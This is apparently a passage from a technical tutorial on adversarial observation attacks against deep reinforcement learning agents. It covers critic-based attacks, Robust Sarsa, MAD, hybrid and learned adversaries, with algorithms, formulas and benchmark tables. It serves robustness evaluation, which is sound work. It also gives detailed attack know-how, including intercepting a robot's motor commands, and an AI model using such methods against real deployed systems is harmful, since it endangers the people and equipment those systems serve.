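
1. Compute each action's score in the true state, together with its lower and upper bounds.
2. Find the highest of the lower bounds. List every action whose upper bound reaches it.
3. Take the listed action with the lowest score in the true state, collect the reward, and move on.

Suppose a game has four actions with these scores:

| Action | Score in s | Lower bound | Upper bound | Listed? |
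|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 | yes |
| Stay | 4.9 | 4.5 | 5.2 | yes |
| Down | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.8 | yes |
| Fire | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 | no |

Up has the highest lower bound, 4.6. Fire has the lowest value, but no permitted observation can raise its score above 2.2, so it can never outscore Up. The test therefore selects Down.

The list never omits an action that the attacker could trigger. The agent chooses an action at some ŝ only if its score there is at least as high as every other action's score, and hence every lower bound. But the list can include actions that no attacker can trigger. For example, Down might reach 4.8 only at observations where Up also scores 5.3, so the test would count a mistake the agent would never make.

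Loose bounds make this worse, and the bounds are loosest for agents without robust training. Even with a somewhat tighter bounding method, Zhang and colleagues could not guarantee any action of their ordinary DQN agents in Pong, Freeway or BankHeist. For such agents, a test of this kind would list at least two actions at every step, some of which may be impossible for any attacker to induce.

The greedy choice errs in the other direction because, like any attack based on clean values, it can miss traps such as state M in the earlier example. The resulting score is therefore not a guaranteed lower bound on the agent's reward, and there may be no real attack that produces it. Oikarinen and colleagues describe it as a good estimate of the reward under the worst possible sequence of attacks. The greedy test follows only one sequence of listed actions. The alternative is to follow every possible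 sequence, and with three actions at each of 100 steps there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sequences.

The meaning of "lowest score" depends on the agent. The published algorithm ranks the listed actions by the network's output, which in a DQN is an estimated value. If an agent's policy network outputs probabilities instead, the same rule picks the action the agent was least likely to take, which may or may not harm the agent.

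### PPO and the value of a state the agent isn't in

PPO's critic estimates only V(s), so it cannot be used to compare actions. To attack PPO agents, Zhang and colleagues used a simple extension of Pattanaik and colleagues' method as a baseline. It searches B(s) for the observation ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ). They explain that this is unsound because V(ŝ) is the value of being in ŝ and acting normally there, while the attacker needs the value of being in s and taking the action the policy would choose in ŝ.

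Following the gradient of V(ŝ) repeats the earlier mistake, because for a deterministic policy V(ŝ) equals Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), the function whose gradient Pattanaik and colleagues followed. Their attack then scored its candidates in the true state, but a value network can't do this because it doesn't take an action as input. The attacker also can't remove the spurious term, because the gradient of V gives only the sum of the two terms. If the agent's normal action is already the best one, the useful term is zero at ŝ = s, so the search starts in a direction unrelated to the agent's actions.

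For the robot with the battery, V(ŝ) = 5ŝ − 2ŝ = 3ŝ. An attacker minimising V shows the robot a reading of 0.5 and expects the value to fall from 3 to 1.5. But the robot slows down to save a battery that isn't low, and the robot's actual value rises to 4.

The measured results partly fit this description. The figures below are average rewards over 50 episodes, with the standard deviation between episodes. SA-PPO is a PPO agent trained with a penalty on how much its actions change when its observations are perturbed. One version computes the penalty using a noisy gradient search for the worst observation, and the other computes it from bounds on the network's output.

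| Robot | Agent | No attack | Lowest V(ŝ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,168 ± 542 | 1,799 ± 935 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO (search) | 3,523 ± 329 | 3,666 ± 8 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO (bounds) | 3,704 ± 2 | 3,698 ± 4 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,620 ± 38 | 4,589 ± 12 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO (search) | 4,912 ± 189 | 5,019 ± 65 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO (bounds) | 4,487 ± 61 | 4,572 ± 52 |
| Humanoid | PPO | 5,271 ± 1,074 | 5,495 ± 119 |
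| Humanoid | SA-PPO (search) | 6,624 ± 26 | 6,587 ± 23 |
| Humanoid | SA-PPO (bounds) | 6,401 ± 157 | 6,398 ± 36 |

The attack reduces the ordinary Walker2d agent's reward by less than 1%, while Robust Sarsa reduces it by about 80% within the same limit. The ordinary Humanoid agent's average reward rises by 224 points under the first attack.

When the paper's reviewers asked about results like these, the authors replied that this was "not a bug". They explained that the search finds the worst-looking state in B(s) and the agent responds with the action for that state, which is more conservative and sometimes keeps the agent from failing. They attributed the smaller gains under random noise to chance.

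Their explanation is plausible, but Humanoid is poor evidence for it. The rise of 224 is only about one and a half standard errors. The large spread in the clean runs also suggests that a few very bad episodes lowered the average. For example, 48 episodes at about 5,490 and two near zero would give almost exactly the reported mean and standard deviation. If so, the agent under attack may have had no such episode in its 50. Random noise, which doesn't make an agent cautious, gave an even higher average with a similarly small spread.

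The SA-PPO agents on Walker2d are better evidence that the attack can raise an agent's reward. Under attack, the version trained with bounds gains 85 points, with a standard error of about 11, and the other version gains 107, with a standard error of about 28. Neither gained from random noise. These gains are unlikely to be due to chance, so the perturbation seems to have helped the agents, though only by about 2%. What the robots were doing can't be determined from the rewards.

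On Hopper, by contrast, the attack reduces the ordinary agent's reward by 43%. This is much more than random noise does and close to the reduction from MAD, which uses no value estimate. The argument against V(ŝ) doesn't imply that the attack must fail. Its objective is unrelated to the damage done, but it may still lead to a harmful action by chance, especially when the agent is a one-legged robot with little margin for error. An evaluator therefore can't treat a high reward under this attack as a sign of robustness.

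An attacker with a simulator could put V to proper use, through the usual link between the two value functions:

Q(s, π(ŝ)) = E[r + γV(s′)]

The attacker would set the simulator to s, apply the action that ŝ triggers, and evaluate V at the resulting state. This gives the right quantity, and the critic evaluates only states that the agent would really be in. However, the search becomes slower and cruder, because every candidate ŝ requires a simulator run and ordinary simulators supply no gradient.

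### Moving the agent instead of the reading

Minimising V is also sound if the attacker can change the environment itself. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use it that way. Their method takes the current observation x and computes a perturbed one in a single step of Euclidean length ε down the critic's slope:

x′ = x − ε ∇V(x) / ‖∇V(x)‖

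The attacker then sets the simulator to a valid state whose true observation is approximately x′. The agent observes its real state and acts on it, so its expected return from there is V(x′) if nobody interferes again. In the battery example, the attacker has actually drained the battery to 0.5, so the forecast of 1.5 is correct.

Schott and colleagues use the attack in training, to expose agents to difficult situations that the simulator would seldom produce on its own, without training a second agent to create them. They report that this improves robustness more than methods that train such an adversary, and takes less computation. The method needs a known mapping from observations back to environment features that can be set, such as the positions of other cars in a driving simulator. This requirement is easy to meet in simulation but mostly impossible to meet outside it.

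They considered attacking the policy network instead, by moving the environment to a state where the agent is less sure of its preferred action. They rejected this because the agent may be unsure precisely when every action is acceptable, which is much the same objection as the one to MAD.

The method is meant to reach states outside the agent's usual experience, but the critic has had the least training in valuing those states, so its estimates there may be wrong. Such errors matter less in training than in an attack, because at worst the agent trains on a state that is not very hard.

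### Value suppression in world-model agents

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared five attack objectives on a different kind of agent, and minimising V(ŝ) was most often the strongest, despite its weak results against PPO.

The agents belong to the Dreamer family. Each one condenses camera images into an internal state with a memory, and learns a model of how that state changes in response to actions. A policy network picks the action from the internal state, and a critic estimates V from the same internal state. The benchmark perturbs only the images, during evaluation, and every attack uses the agent's weights. It compares these objectives:

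- policy divergence, which moves the action distribution as far as possible from the clean one, as MAD does
- policy entropy, which makes the agent's choice of action as random as possible
- value suppression, which minimises the critic's V for the perturbed internal state
- latent drift, which moves the internal state away from its clean counterpart
- dynamics consistency, which widens the gap between the internal state inferred from the image and the one predicted from memory

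Four agents and 20 simulated tasks make 80 agent-task pairs. Half the tasks come from MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm manipulation problems, and half from the DeepMind Control Suite, which has tasks such as walking and balancing a pole. Value suppression did the most damage in 32 pairs, policy entropy in 28, policy divergence in 12, and the other two attacks in 4 each.

The attacks are much closer in average score than in number of wins, which doesn't measure how much each attack won by. The score below is the agent's performance averaged over a range of perturbation sizes, where 1 means the maximum score at every size and a lower score means a stronger attack.

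| Agent and tasks | Random noise | Policy divergence | Policy entropy | Value suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer, MetaWorld | 0.873 | 0.587 | 0.468 | 0.497 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE, MetaWorld | 0.930 | 0.519 | 0.436 | 0.427 |
| R2-Dreamer, Control Suite | 0.819 | 0.351 | 0.381 | 0.350 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE, Control Suite | 0.763 | 0.319 | 0.304 | 0.313 |

Value suppression gives the lowest figure in two rows and policy entropy in the other two, and the lowest figure is never more than 0.029 below the next lowest. On these figures, the value attack is about as good as the better of the two policy attacks. Its lead is clearer for these two agents when the attacker perturbs only every second image. On the four tasks used for that test, value suppression reduces the agents to 0.678 and 0.616, compared with 0.719 and 0.670 for the best policy objective.

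Value suppression also transfers comparatively well between agents. On one task, in which a simple arm reaches for a target, Zhang, Tan and colleagues computed perturbations on one agent and tested them on the others. Value suppression and policy entropy had the largest average effect, so an attacker who has a similar agent may not need the victim's weights.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues suggest that this objective works here, despite barely affecting PPO on Walker2d, because an agent whose critic underestimates promising states may avoid useful actions. That explanation is hard to reconcile with how these agents run. The critic shapes the policy during training, but the benchmark attacks trained agents, whose policy picks actions from the internal state without using the critic.

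A likelier reason is that the policy and the critic read the same internal state, so a perturbation strong enough to ruin the critic's estimate also distorts the state the policy acts on. Image inputs matter as well. Slightly shifted joint readings from a walking robot still describe a possible posture, and a competent policy can respond to it sensibly. An image with carefully chosen noise may produce an internal state that matches no situation the agent has ever been in, leaving it no cautious action to take. The agent's memory then carries part of the damage into later steps. None of these effects depends on the attacker knowing which actions would reduce the agent's reward, and the benchmark provides no comparison that would separate the explanations.

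Such a comparison should be possible, because a world-model agent contains the simulator that an attacker on PPO would have to find elsewhere. The attacker could start from the internal state for the true image, apply the action that the perturbed image triggers, use the agent's world model to predict the reward and the next internal state, and evaluate V there. All of these operations are differentiable, so the usual gradient search would work. The result would estimate Q(s, π(ŝ)), the quantity in the corrected critic attack, which none of the five objectives in the benchmark computes.

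## Robust Sarsa: a value function trained on the finished policy

An attacker who has no usable Q network can train one. Because the policy no longer changes, the attacker only has to run the agent and fit the network to the recorded data. Zhang and colleagues call their version Robust Sarsa (RS). They did not rely on the agent's own critic because it may be poorly trained, the running agent never uses it, and PPO and the older algorithm TRPO leave only a critic for V(s).

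Zhang and colleagues describe RS as "critic independent". It doesn't use the agent's critic, but it still needs its own, and a bad one will make a fragile policy look robust. The evaluator controls the training, though, and can repeat it when an attack is suspiciously weak. Even a perfect RS value function gives only the clean value, so the attack can still miss traps like state M.

### The loss and the algorithm

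Each recorded step holds Sarsa's usual five items, s, a, r, s′ and a′. For a batch of N such steps, RS minimises

L = Σ [r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]² + λ Σ max over â in B(a) of [Q(s,â) − Q(s,a)]²

The first sum is the squared temporal-difference error of ordinary Sarsa, and the second is the robustness penalty. B(a) is a small ball of actions around the recorded action a, for example every action within 0.05 of it in each coordinate when actions run from 0 to 1. Each term of the penalty is the largest squared difference between the estimated value of a and that of any action in B(a). The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the temporal-difference error.

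The penalty applies only to changes in the action. Q does not need to be smooth in the state, because the corrected critic attack holds the true state fixed and changes only the action.

Training and attack run as follows.

1. Start with a random Q network and a ball of radius zero.
2. Run the policy and record a batch of steps.
3. Compute the temporal-difference loss on the batch.
4. For each recorded action, compute an upper bound on how much Q can change within the ball.
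5. Adjust the weights of the Q network to lower the loss plus λ times the squared bounds. Leave the policy alone.
6. Widen the ball a little, according to a fixed schedule, and repeat from 2 until training ends.
7. Use the finished Q in the corrected critic attack.

At radius zero the ball contains only the recorded action, so the penalty is zero and training begins as plain Sarsa. Zhang and colleagues say only that widening the ball makes the value function gradually more robust. Starting at radius zero likely also helps because a randomly initialized network under a heavy penalty might settle near a constant before it learned anything about the actions.

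The squared error contains Q twice, in the estimate Q(s,a) and in the target r + γQ(s′,a′). Standard Sarsa treats the target as fixed and adjusts only Q(s,a), while gradient descent on the loss as printed would also change the target. In a game with random outcomes, the two methods can converge to different values. The difference matters less for simulated robots, where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

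Double Q-learning, a common way to stabilise such estimates, uses two Q networks. Zhang and colleagues found that a single network was enough in most settings and usually converged faster, since the policy it evaluates does not change. Training takes a few minutes for a simulated robot, according to Zhang, Chen and colleagues in *ATLA robust RL*, the code for their 2021 paper on learned adversaries. They also advise checking that the Q loss is close to zero by the end of training.

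### Bounding the largest change

Step 4 requires the largest change in Q within the ball, which no quick method finds exactly. A gradient search could miss the largest change, which training would then leave in place. RS instead uses convex relaxation to compute an upper bound on the largest change. If training lowers this bound far enough, the largest change must also shrink.

The relaxation encloses each bend in the network between straight lines, which are easy to add up and to maximise. Take a tiny network with a single action a between −0.05 and 0.05 and two hidden units:

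h₁ = max(0, 0.1 + 4a)

h₂ = max(0, 0.1 − 4a)

Q = 100 − 10(h₁ + h₂)

At a = 0, Q is 98. Carrying ranges through the network layer by layer gives each unit a range of 0 to 0.3 and Q a range of 94 to 100. By this calculation, Q might change by as much as 4. But the two units can't both be at 0.3, since one rises as the other falls.

Straight-line bounds preserve this connection. Over the whole ball, h₁ lies between 0.1 + 4a and 0.15 + 3a, and h₂ lies between 0.1 − 4a and 0.15 − 3a. Adding these bounds cancels a, so h₁ + h₂ lies between 0.2 and 0.3. Q therefore lies between 97 and 98, and the largest possible change is 1, which is exact in this case.

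Zhang and colleagues combine the two methods because other researchers had found training on layer-by-layer ranges alone unstable. The combination takes a few times as much computation as running the network normally. For larger networks, the bounds still somewhat overestimate how much Q can change. This makes the penalty too large, so a given λ flattens Q more than the formula suggests.

### What the recorded actions leave open

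The penalty is necessary because a trained policy takes nearly the same action every time it is in a given state. A DDPG policy is deterministic, so every recorded action equals π(s), and the temporal-difference loss constrains Q only at those state-action pairs.

Suppose some Q fits the record perfectly. Then Q(s, a) + c(a − π(s)) fits just as well for any number c, because the added term is zero at every recorded pair, where a = π(s). But its slope in the action differs by c. The record therefore determines V(s) but does not constrain the slope ∂Q/∂a at all. The critic attack uses this slope to choose which way to push the action, and in the finished network the slope depends only on how the network extrapolates.

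PPO agents are easier to learn from because they sample their actions. In the code for the 2021 paper, the command that trains the value function leaves this sampling on, and the command that runs the attack turns it off. The record therefore shows what follows from actions slightly to either side of the usual one. It holds little about actions more than two standard deviations away, and an attack may well trigger those. (The value function also describes an agent that samples its actions, while the attack is on one that doesn't. The mismatch is probably small.)

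A DDPG agent's own critic has one advantage over RS. During training, the agent adds random noise to its actions to explore, and the critic learns from the results. RS trains its critic from scratch, and if the attacker runs the finished policy without noise, the training data don't show what a different action would have done.

### A false dip

Suppose the true action value in some state is 100 − 50a, and the agent acts at a = 0. A negative action would be slightly better, but trained agents are rarely perfect. The learned Q has the right value at a = 0 and roughly the right slope, except for a narrow dip of 20 at a = −0.04. No recorded action lies near the dip, so training on the temporal-difference loss can't remove it.

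If the attacker can shift the action by up to 0.1 either way, its best choice is 0.1, which is worth 95. But the search ends in the dip, where the attacker estimates the action's value at 82. The true value is 102, so the attack raises the agent's return by 2.

With a radius of 0.05, the ball around the recorded action contains the dip. Q changes by 18 between a = 0 and the bottom of the dip, so the penalty is 18² = 324. Once the dip is gone, the largest change in the ball is 2.5, due to the true slope, and the penalty is 6.25. Removing the dip doesn't worsen the fit, so it lowers the total loss even when λ is small.

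A radius of 0.02 would not have affected the dip. It makes sense to try several radii because the penalty smooths Q only near actions the agent took, and an attack can push the action well beyond that region, where Q may have other dips.

The penalty applies to real dips in Q as well as false ones. If the wall in the earlier driving example lies within the ball, Q really does fall from 100 to 0 there, and representing that drop incurs a penalty of 10,000. RS assumes that the true value changes gradually with the action. Where that is wrong, the penalty tends to hide the most damaging actions from the attacker, and only recorded crashes can counteract this.

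### What a large λ removes

An excessive penalty flattens true slopes along with false dips. In the same example, suppose the agent samples its actions around 0 with standard deviation σ, and the network can learn any straight line Q = 100 − ka. The average squared error of the fit is then (50 − k)²σ². With a ball of radius ρ, the penalty is λk²ρ². Their sum is smallest at

k = 50σ² / (σ² + λρ²)

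With σ = 0.1, the learned slope k compares with the true slope of 50 as follows:

| Radius ρ | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48.8 | 40.0 | 14.3 |
| 0.3 | 26.3 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

Even the slope of 0.5 would work for an agent with a single action. Attackers usually keep only the sign of the gradient, so any slope with the right sign gives the same perturbation.

The damage appears when the agent controls several joints and the attacker has to weigh one against another. With a per-coordinate ball, the largest change of Q is ρ times the sum of the slopes' absolute values, and the penalty squares this sum. This shrinks every slope by the same amount, so the smallest ones reach zero first. Suppose two joints have true slopes of 50 and 10. At λ = 1 and ρ = 0.05, the learned slopes are 40 and 0. The attacker then has no information about the second joint, although moving it would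 still have reduced the agent's return.

If a policy never varies its actions (σ = 0), the formula gives k = 0 for every positive λ, because a completely flat Q fits the record perfectly and incurs no penalty. Real training evidently doesn't produce a completely flat Q, since RS attacks on DDPG agents work. The network has a limited size and covers all states at once, so it may attribute some of the differences in return between states to the action, though not necessarily correctly.

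### Results with and without the penalty

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty by running the attack with and without it in 25 settings, over 50 episodes each. Fifteen settings use PPO agents on three robots, and ten use DDPG agents on five tasks. The selection below includes the largest successes and the clearest failure. Ant is a four-legged robot, Reacher is an arm that reaches for a target, and InvertedPendulum is a cart that balances a pole.

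| Task and agent | No attack | Sarsa without penalty | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3,168 | 2,757 | 779 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO (search) | 3,523 | 3,643 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,620 | 2,225 | 914 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 5,271 | 716 | 1,036 |
| Humanoid, SA-PPO (bounds) | 6,401 | 6,241 | 4,707 |
| Ant, DDPG | 1,487 | 700 | 336 |
| InvertedPendulum, DDPG | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 |
| Reacher, DDPG | −4.4 | −24.1 | −21.7 |

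The attack with the penalty was stronger in 19 settings, weaker in 5 and equal in 1. Six of the 19 are weak evidence that the penalty helps, because an earlier form of adversarial training had already ruined the agents. One of these agents, trained on Walker2d, scored −11 with no attack, and the penalty moved its score under attack from −10.8 to −11.6.

The remaining results still favor the penalty. In 12 of the other 13 successes, the difference exceeds three standard errors. Of the five failures, only the ordinary Humanoid agent shows a difference clearly larger than chance, at about five standard errors. Humanoid has more joints than the other robots, so the loss of small slopes could be part of the reason, but nobody appears to have tested this.

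On InvertedPendulum, the maximum score is 1,000, for keeping the pole up until the episode ends. Plain Sarsa never made the pole fall in 50 episodes, while RS brought it down after about 92 steps every time. The agent controls only the force on the cart, so the attacker's main decision is whether to push that force up or down. A value function whose slope has the wrong sign would lead the attacker to push it in the direction that helps the agent.

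A fair comparison matters most here, but Zhang and colleagues do not say how many attempts each version had. They report trying several values of λ and keeping the value function that reduced the reward most. Plain Sarsa has no λ or radius to vary, so it had a single attempt unless they retrained it from different random starting weights. If the sign of a slope were about as likely to be wrong as right, a single attempt would often fail and the best of many would nearly always succeed, even if the penalty contributed nothing.

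That is an extreme possibility, and it is harder to believe for Hopper, where three usable agents all showed large differences. A fair test would be to train plain Sarsa as many times as RS, with different starting weights each time, and keep its best result too.

For Hopper, the paper also reports identical RS rewards under two perturbation limits, 0.075 in its main results and 0.05 in the comparison. If the attacks without the penalty used 0.05, their smaller limit explains part of the gap. The limits for the other two robots agree, so the discrepancy is more likely a misprint.

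### Thirty value functions for each agent

RS has two settings of its own, the weight λ and the final radius of the ball, and no combination suits every agent. *SA DDPG*, the code by Zhang, Chen and colleagues for DDPG agents, includes a script that tries six radii from 0.02 to 0.3 with five values of λ from 0.1 to 10. The script trains a separate value function for each of the 30 combinations and attacks the agent with each one. The evaluator then takes the lowest average reward. At 50 episodes per attack, testing one agent takes 1,500 episodes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also suggest training repeatedly at the same settings, because the results vary from run to run.

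The default settings often do most of the work. For an ordinary PPO agent on Ant, which scores over 5,000 undisturbed, Zhang and colleagues say to expect a reward below 500 from a single RS attack with the defaults, and below 300 after the full search. The search matters more when the question is whether a supposedly robust agent really is robust, since one unlucky value function could give it a pass. (Keeping the lowest of 30 averages also makes the attack look slightly stronger than it is.)

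The learning rate needs adjusting to the scale of the rewards, but λ does not. If every reward were ten times as large, the temporal-difference loss and the penalty would both grow a hundredfold, so the same λ would strike the same balance between them. Zhang and colleagues warn that tasks with large, unnormalised rewards have larger Q values and need a higher learning rate, or the network's estimates won't reach those values before training ends.

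Zhang and colleagues used the same 30 combinations in their 2021 paper and screened agents partly with RS, which takes little computation. They trained each kind of agent 21 times, ranked the 21 by their lowest reward under random noise, the critic attack, MAD and RS, and picked the median agent. They then tested only that agent against the learned adversaries, which take far more computation. They also used RS to track robustness during training. One kind of Ant agent scored 216 under RS a fifth of the way through training and 4,136 at the end.

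### Robust Sarsa compared with MAD

The 2021 paper attacked seven kinds of agent on four robots, which gives 28 comparisons between RS and MAD. RS produced the lower reward in 25 of them. It had 30 attempts for each agent, and the paper mentions no such search for MAD, but many of the differences are large:

| Robot | Agent | No attack | MAD | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 |
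| HalfCheetah | PPO | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 |
| Ant | PPO with memory | 5,696 | 3,800 | 1,069 |
| Hopper | PPO trained against an adversary | 2,559 | 1,679 | 2,329 |
| Walker2d | PPO trained against an adversary | 3,138 | 2,596 | 3,367 |

The agents with memory use an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. Their actions depend on earlier observations, so the expected return depends on the memory as well as the current state. In the published RS algorithm, Q takes only the state and the action as input. RS nevertheless beat MAD in all 12 comparisons on these agents, so a value function that does not take the memory as input can still be useful for guiding the attack.

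RS failed on the agents in the last two rows, which were trained by alternating between improving the agent and improving an adversary that attacked it. On Walker2d, none of the 30 value functions reduced the agent's average reward below its undisturbed level, but MAD lowered it by 542 and a learned adversary lowered it by more. An evaluator who used only RS would have concluded that this agent was immune to attack. The third of MAD's three wins over RS was a narrow one, on an SA-PPO agent in Walker2d.

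RS has also been less effective against DDPG. On Ant, it reduced the ordinary agent's reward to 336 after tuning, while *SA DDPG* reports a reward below 200 under MAD, which needs no value function. RS was the strongest attack on the ordinary DDPG agents for Hopper and InvertedPendulum, but another attack did more damage on Ant, Reacher and Walker2d. This pattern would be expected if data without variation in the actions provides little information about slopes. However, five agents are too few to confirm that explanation, and the algorithms were tested on partly different tasks.

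### The hybrid attack

Since RS and MAD fail in different places, Zhang and colleagues combined them. The hybrid attack searches for the observation ŝ that minimises

α Q(s, π(ŝ)) − (1 − α) KL(ŝ)

where KL(ŝ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that MAD maximises. At α = 1 this is RS, and at α = 0 it is MAD. In between, the attack prefers actions that look costly and are also far from the normal one. One attraction is that a large change of action may carry the agent out of the region where Q is nearly flat.

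The two parts have different units, so α has to balance them. The paper recommends values close to 1 because Q may be much larger than the divergence. This advice looks backwards for the formula as printed. If Q changes a hundred times as fast as the divergence, equal influence requires an α of about 0.01. The advice would make sense if the weight applied to the MAD part. The released code seems to work that way, since Zhang and colleagues recommend finding the best RS value function first and then trying a ratio above zero to bring in MAD. Anyone who reimplements the attack from the paper should check the sizes of the two gradients.

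They tried several values of α and reported the lowest reward. In the 15 PPO settings of the 2020 paper, the hybrid gave a lower reward than RS alone in 11 and a higher one in 4. Most of the reductions could easily be due to chance. The clearest was on the ordinary Hopper agent, whose reward fell from 779 to 734. The largest on an ordinary agent was on Humanoid, from 1,036 to 884, or about two standard errors. On the SA-PPO agents, where a stronger attack would be most informative, the hybrid barely changed the result.

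The hybrid attack reduced the DDPG agent's reward on Ant to about 150, less than half its reward under RS alone. But MAD alone already reduced it to below 200, so most of the improvement over RS probably comes from MAD. The hybrid seems most useful when the value function may be poor.

### Altering the actions directly

An attacker who can change the agent's actions, for example by intercepting the commands to a robot's motors, doesn't need the policy network. The attacker can learn Q by watching the agent, then at each step replace the agent's action a with the permitted action â that has the lowest Q(s,â). Zhang and colleagues considered this black-box use of RS outside the scope of their paper and ran no experiments on it.

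This search is easier than the search over observations because the attacker can follow ∂Q/∂a directly. If Q is nearly linear over the permitted range, the attacker pushes every action coordinate to its limit in the direction that lowers Q. In the example above, with a limit of 0.05, the attacker would change the action from 0 to 0.05, reducing the return from 100 to 97.5.

The penalty is more of a problem when the attacker changes actions directly. If the attacker may change each action by 0.05 and trained Q with a ball of radius 0.05, the penalty has flattened Q in exactly the region the attacker will search. Q's gradient may still point in a useful direction, but any sharp drop in the true value within that region will be hard to find.

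This attacker can solve the coverage problem, however, by adding small random changes to the agent's actions while collecting data, since it sees each intended action before deciding what to pass on to the motors. Each record should then contain the altered action as a, because the robot carried out that action, and the agent's intended next action as a′, even if the attacker alters that one too. The target r + γQ(s′,a′) then estimates the clean action value. Because the recorded actions now vary, the slope of Q no longer depends on extrapolation alone.

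An attacker who alters observations could also alter them in a simulator. Someone with the policy's weights can compute π(s′) at any state and use it as a′, whatever action the simulator carries out. The method would then be off-policy, like the training of DDPG's critic, and no longer Sarsa. This might also reduce the need for the penalty, since the recorded data would correct many false dips in the learned values.

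### Robust Sarsa and policies that are still changing

RS is better suited to evaluating a finished agent than to training one. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) still limits changes to each coordinate of the observation separately, as Zhang and colleagues did, so RS could attack its agents without modification.

An attack used during training has to keep up with a policy that changes after every update. A value function fitted to an earlier policy becomes outdated, and a few minutes of RS training per update would soon take longer than training the agent. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* continues training its agents under attack and uses the agent's own critic to compute the attacks. Each attack takes one gradient step on the observation, backpropagating from the critic through the policy network. The critic learns alongside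 the policy, so it stays roughly current and needs no extra training. However, the attack then depends on the critic's quality, which is the problem that led Zhang and colleagues to develop RS.

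## Estimating value under continued attack

Robust Sarsa values a wrong action as if the attack stopped afterwards, so it can miss traps like state M. An attacker who plans to keep attacking needs the agent's value under continued attack. The attacker can learn this value by attacking the agent many thousands of times and recording its rewards. Alternatively, the attacker can work out which actions a perturbation could trigger in each state, then use recordings of the agent's normal behaviour to compute the sequence of those actions that is worst for the agent.

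### An adversary trained like an agent

Finding the best attack on a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, so a standard training algorithm can look for the answer. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues train a second network, the learned adversary, in this way:

1. The adversary receives the true state s and outputs a perturbation Δ, with one number for each coordinate.
2. Clip s + Δ to the perturbation set B(s) and show the result to the agent.
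3. The agent acts, the environment moves from s to s′, and the agent receives a reward r.
4. Record s, Δ, s′ and the adversary's reward, −r.
5. After a batch of such steps, use PPO to make the perturbations that led to high totals more likely, and repeat.

PPO trains a value network alongside the adversary, using episodes in which the adversary perturbs every observation. The network therefore estimates −V_ν(s), the negative of the agent's value under attack. If the agent earns less after a perturbation than the network predicted, the perturbation was unusually harmful, and PPO makes it more likely. The attack does not run a gradient search on this network.

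An exact critic attack stops after one round of policy iteration, but the learned adversary keeps improving, and its value estimates change as it does. Once the adversary has learned to do damage at M, the value network predicts a low return for the agent there, and PPO starts to favour perturbations that steer the agent towards M.

The attacker needs neither the policy's weights nor its gradients, because the training treats the agent as a part of the environment. The finished adversary is also quick to use, since one pass through the network replaces the K rounds of a gradient search. But training it requires, in practice, a copy of the agent and a simulator, and someone who can only watch a deployed agent has neither. (Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they call this the optimal attack, because a neural network trained by PPO may settle for something less.)

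### The learned adversary against Robust Sarsa

Zhang and colleagues attacked ordinary PPO agents and SA-PPO agents on four simulated robots, with 50 episodes per attack:

| Robot | PPO, no attack | PPO, RS | PPO, learned adversary | SA-PPO, no attack | SA-PPO, RS | SA-PPO, learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 4,487 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
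| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 |

The negative rewards for the ordinary HalfCheetah and Ant agents are the most informative. In the episodes that Zhang and colleagues illustrate, RS stops the robot, which leaves it with a small positive reward, while the learned adversary makes it travel in the wrong direction, giving it a negative reward.

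The difference between the two kinds of value would explain this. If nobody interferes afterwards, one step backwards barely reduces the agent's return, because the agent turns round and carries on. An attacker using a clean value function therefore has almost no reason to trigger that step. Travelling backwards for a whole episode reduces the return greatly, but an attacker has reason to start this only if it expects to continue the attack.

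Zhang and colleagues used 30 value functions for RS but trained between 100 and 200 adversaries per agent for the other attack, varying PPO's learning rates, whether those rates declined during training, and how much PPO encouraged random exploration. For both attacks, they reported the lowest average reward. Picking the lowest of 200 averages exaggerates an attack's strength slightly more than picking the lowest of 30. If chance alone separated the candidates, this would account for about 100 of the 1,140 points between the two attacks on the ordinary Ant agent, so the gap is real. The larger search may also have made the attack stronger by finding settings at which PPO trains well, which is a legitimate advantage.

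### Why the better target can lose

The learned adversary gave a lower reward than RS for 23 of the 28 agents in the 2021 paper. RS gave the lower reward for the other five, three on Walker2d and two on HalfCheetah, by 244 to 539 points. Only one of these five differences, on Walker2d, exceeds two standard errors, so some may be due to chance. But even a tie is a poor result for the learned adversary, because it had several times as many attempts.

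An optimal attack is at least as strong as RS when measured by discounted return, because RS is itself one of the permitted attacks. If RS really does outperform the attack PPO learned, then PPO failed to find a stronger permitted attack.

PPO trains the adversary on the right objective, but it might fail because it has only noisy evidence about how to reach that objective. On Ant, the adversary has to choose 111 numbers at every step, while the agent chooses only eight motor torques. The adversary isn't given the direction in which each reading moves the agent's action, so it has to learn this by varying its perturbations at random and observing the total reward, which also depends on everything else that happened in the episode. RS has the wrong objective but can follow it precisely, because it computes how each reading affects the action directly from the gradient of the policy network.

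The number of readings can't fully explain the difference, though. All seven Ant agents lost more reward to the learned adversary than to RS, and the agents that resisted the learned adversary have only 17 readings each.

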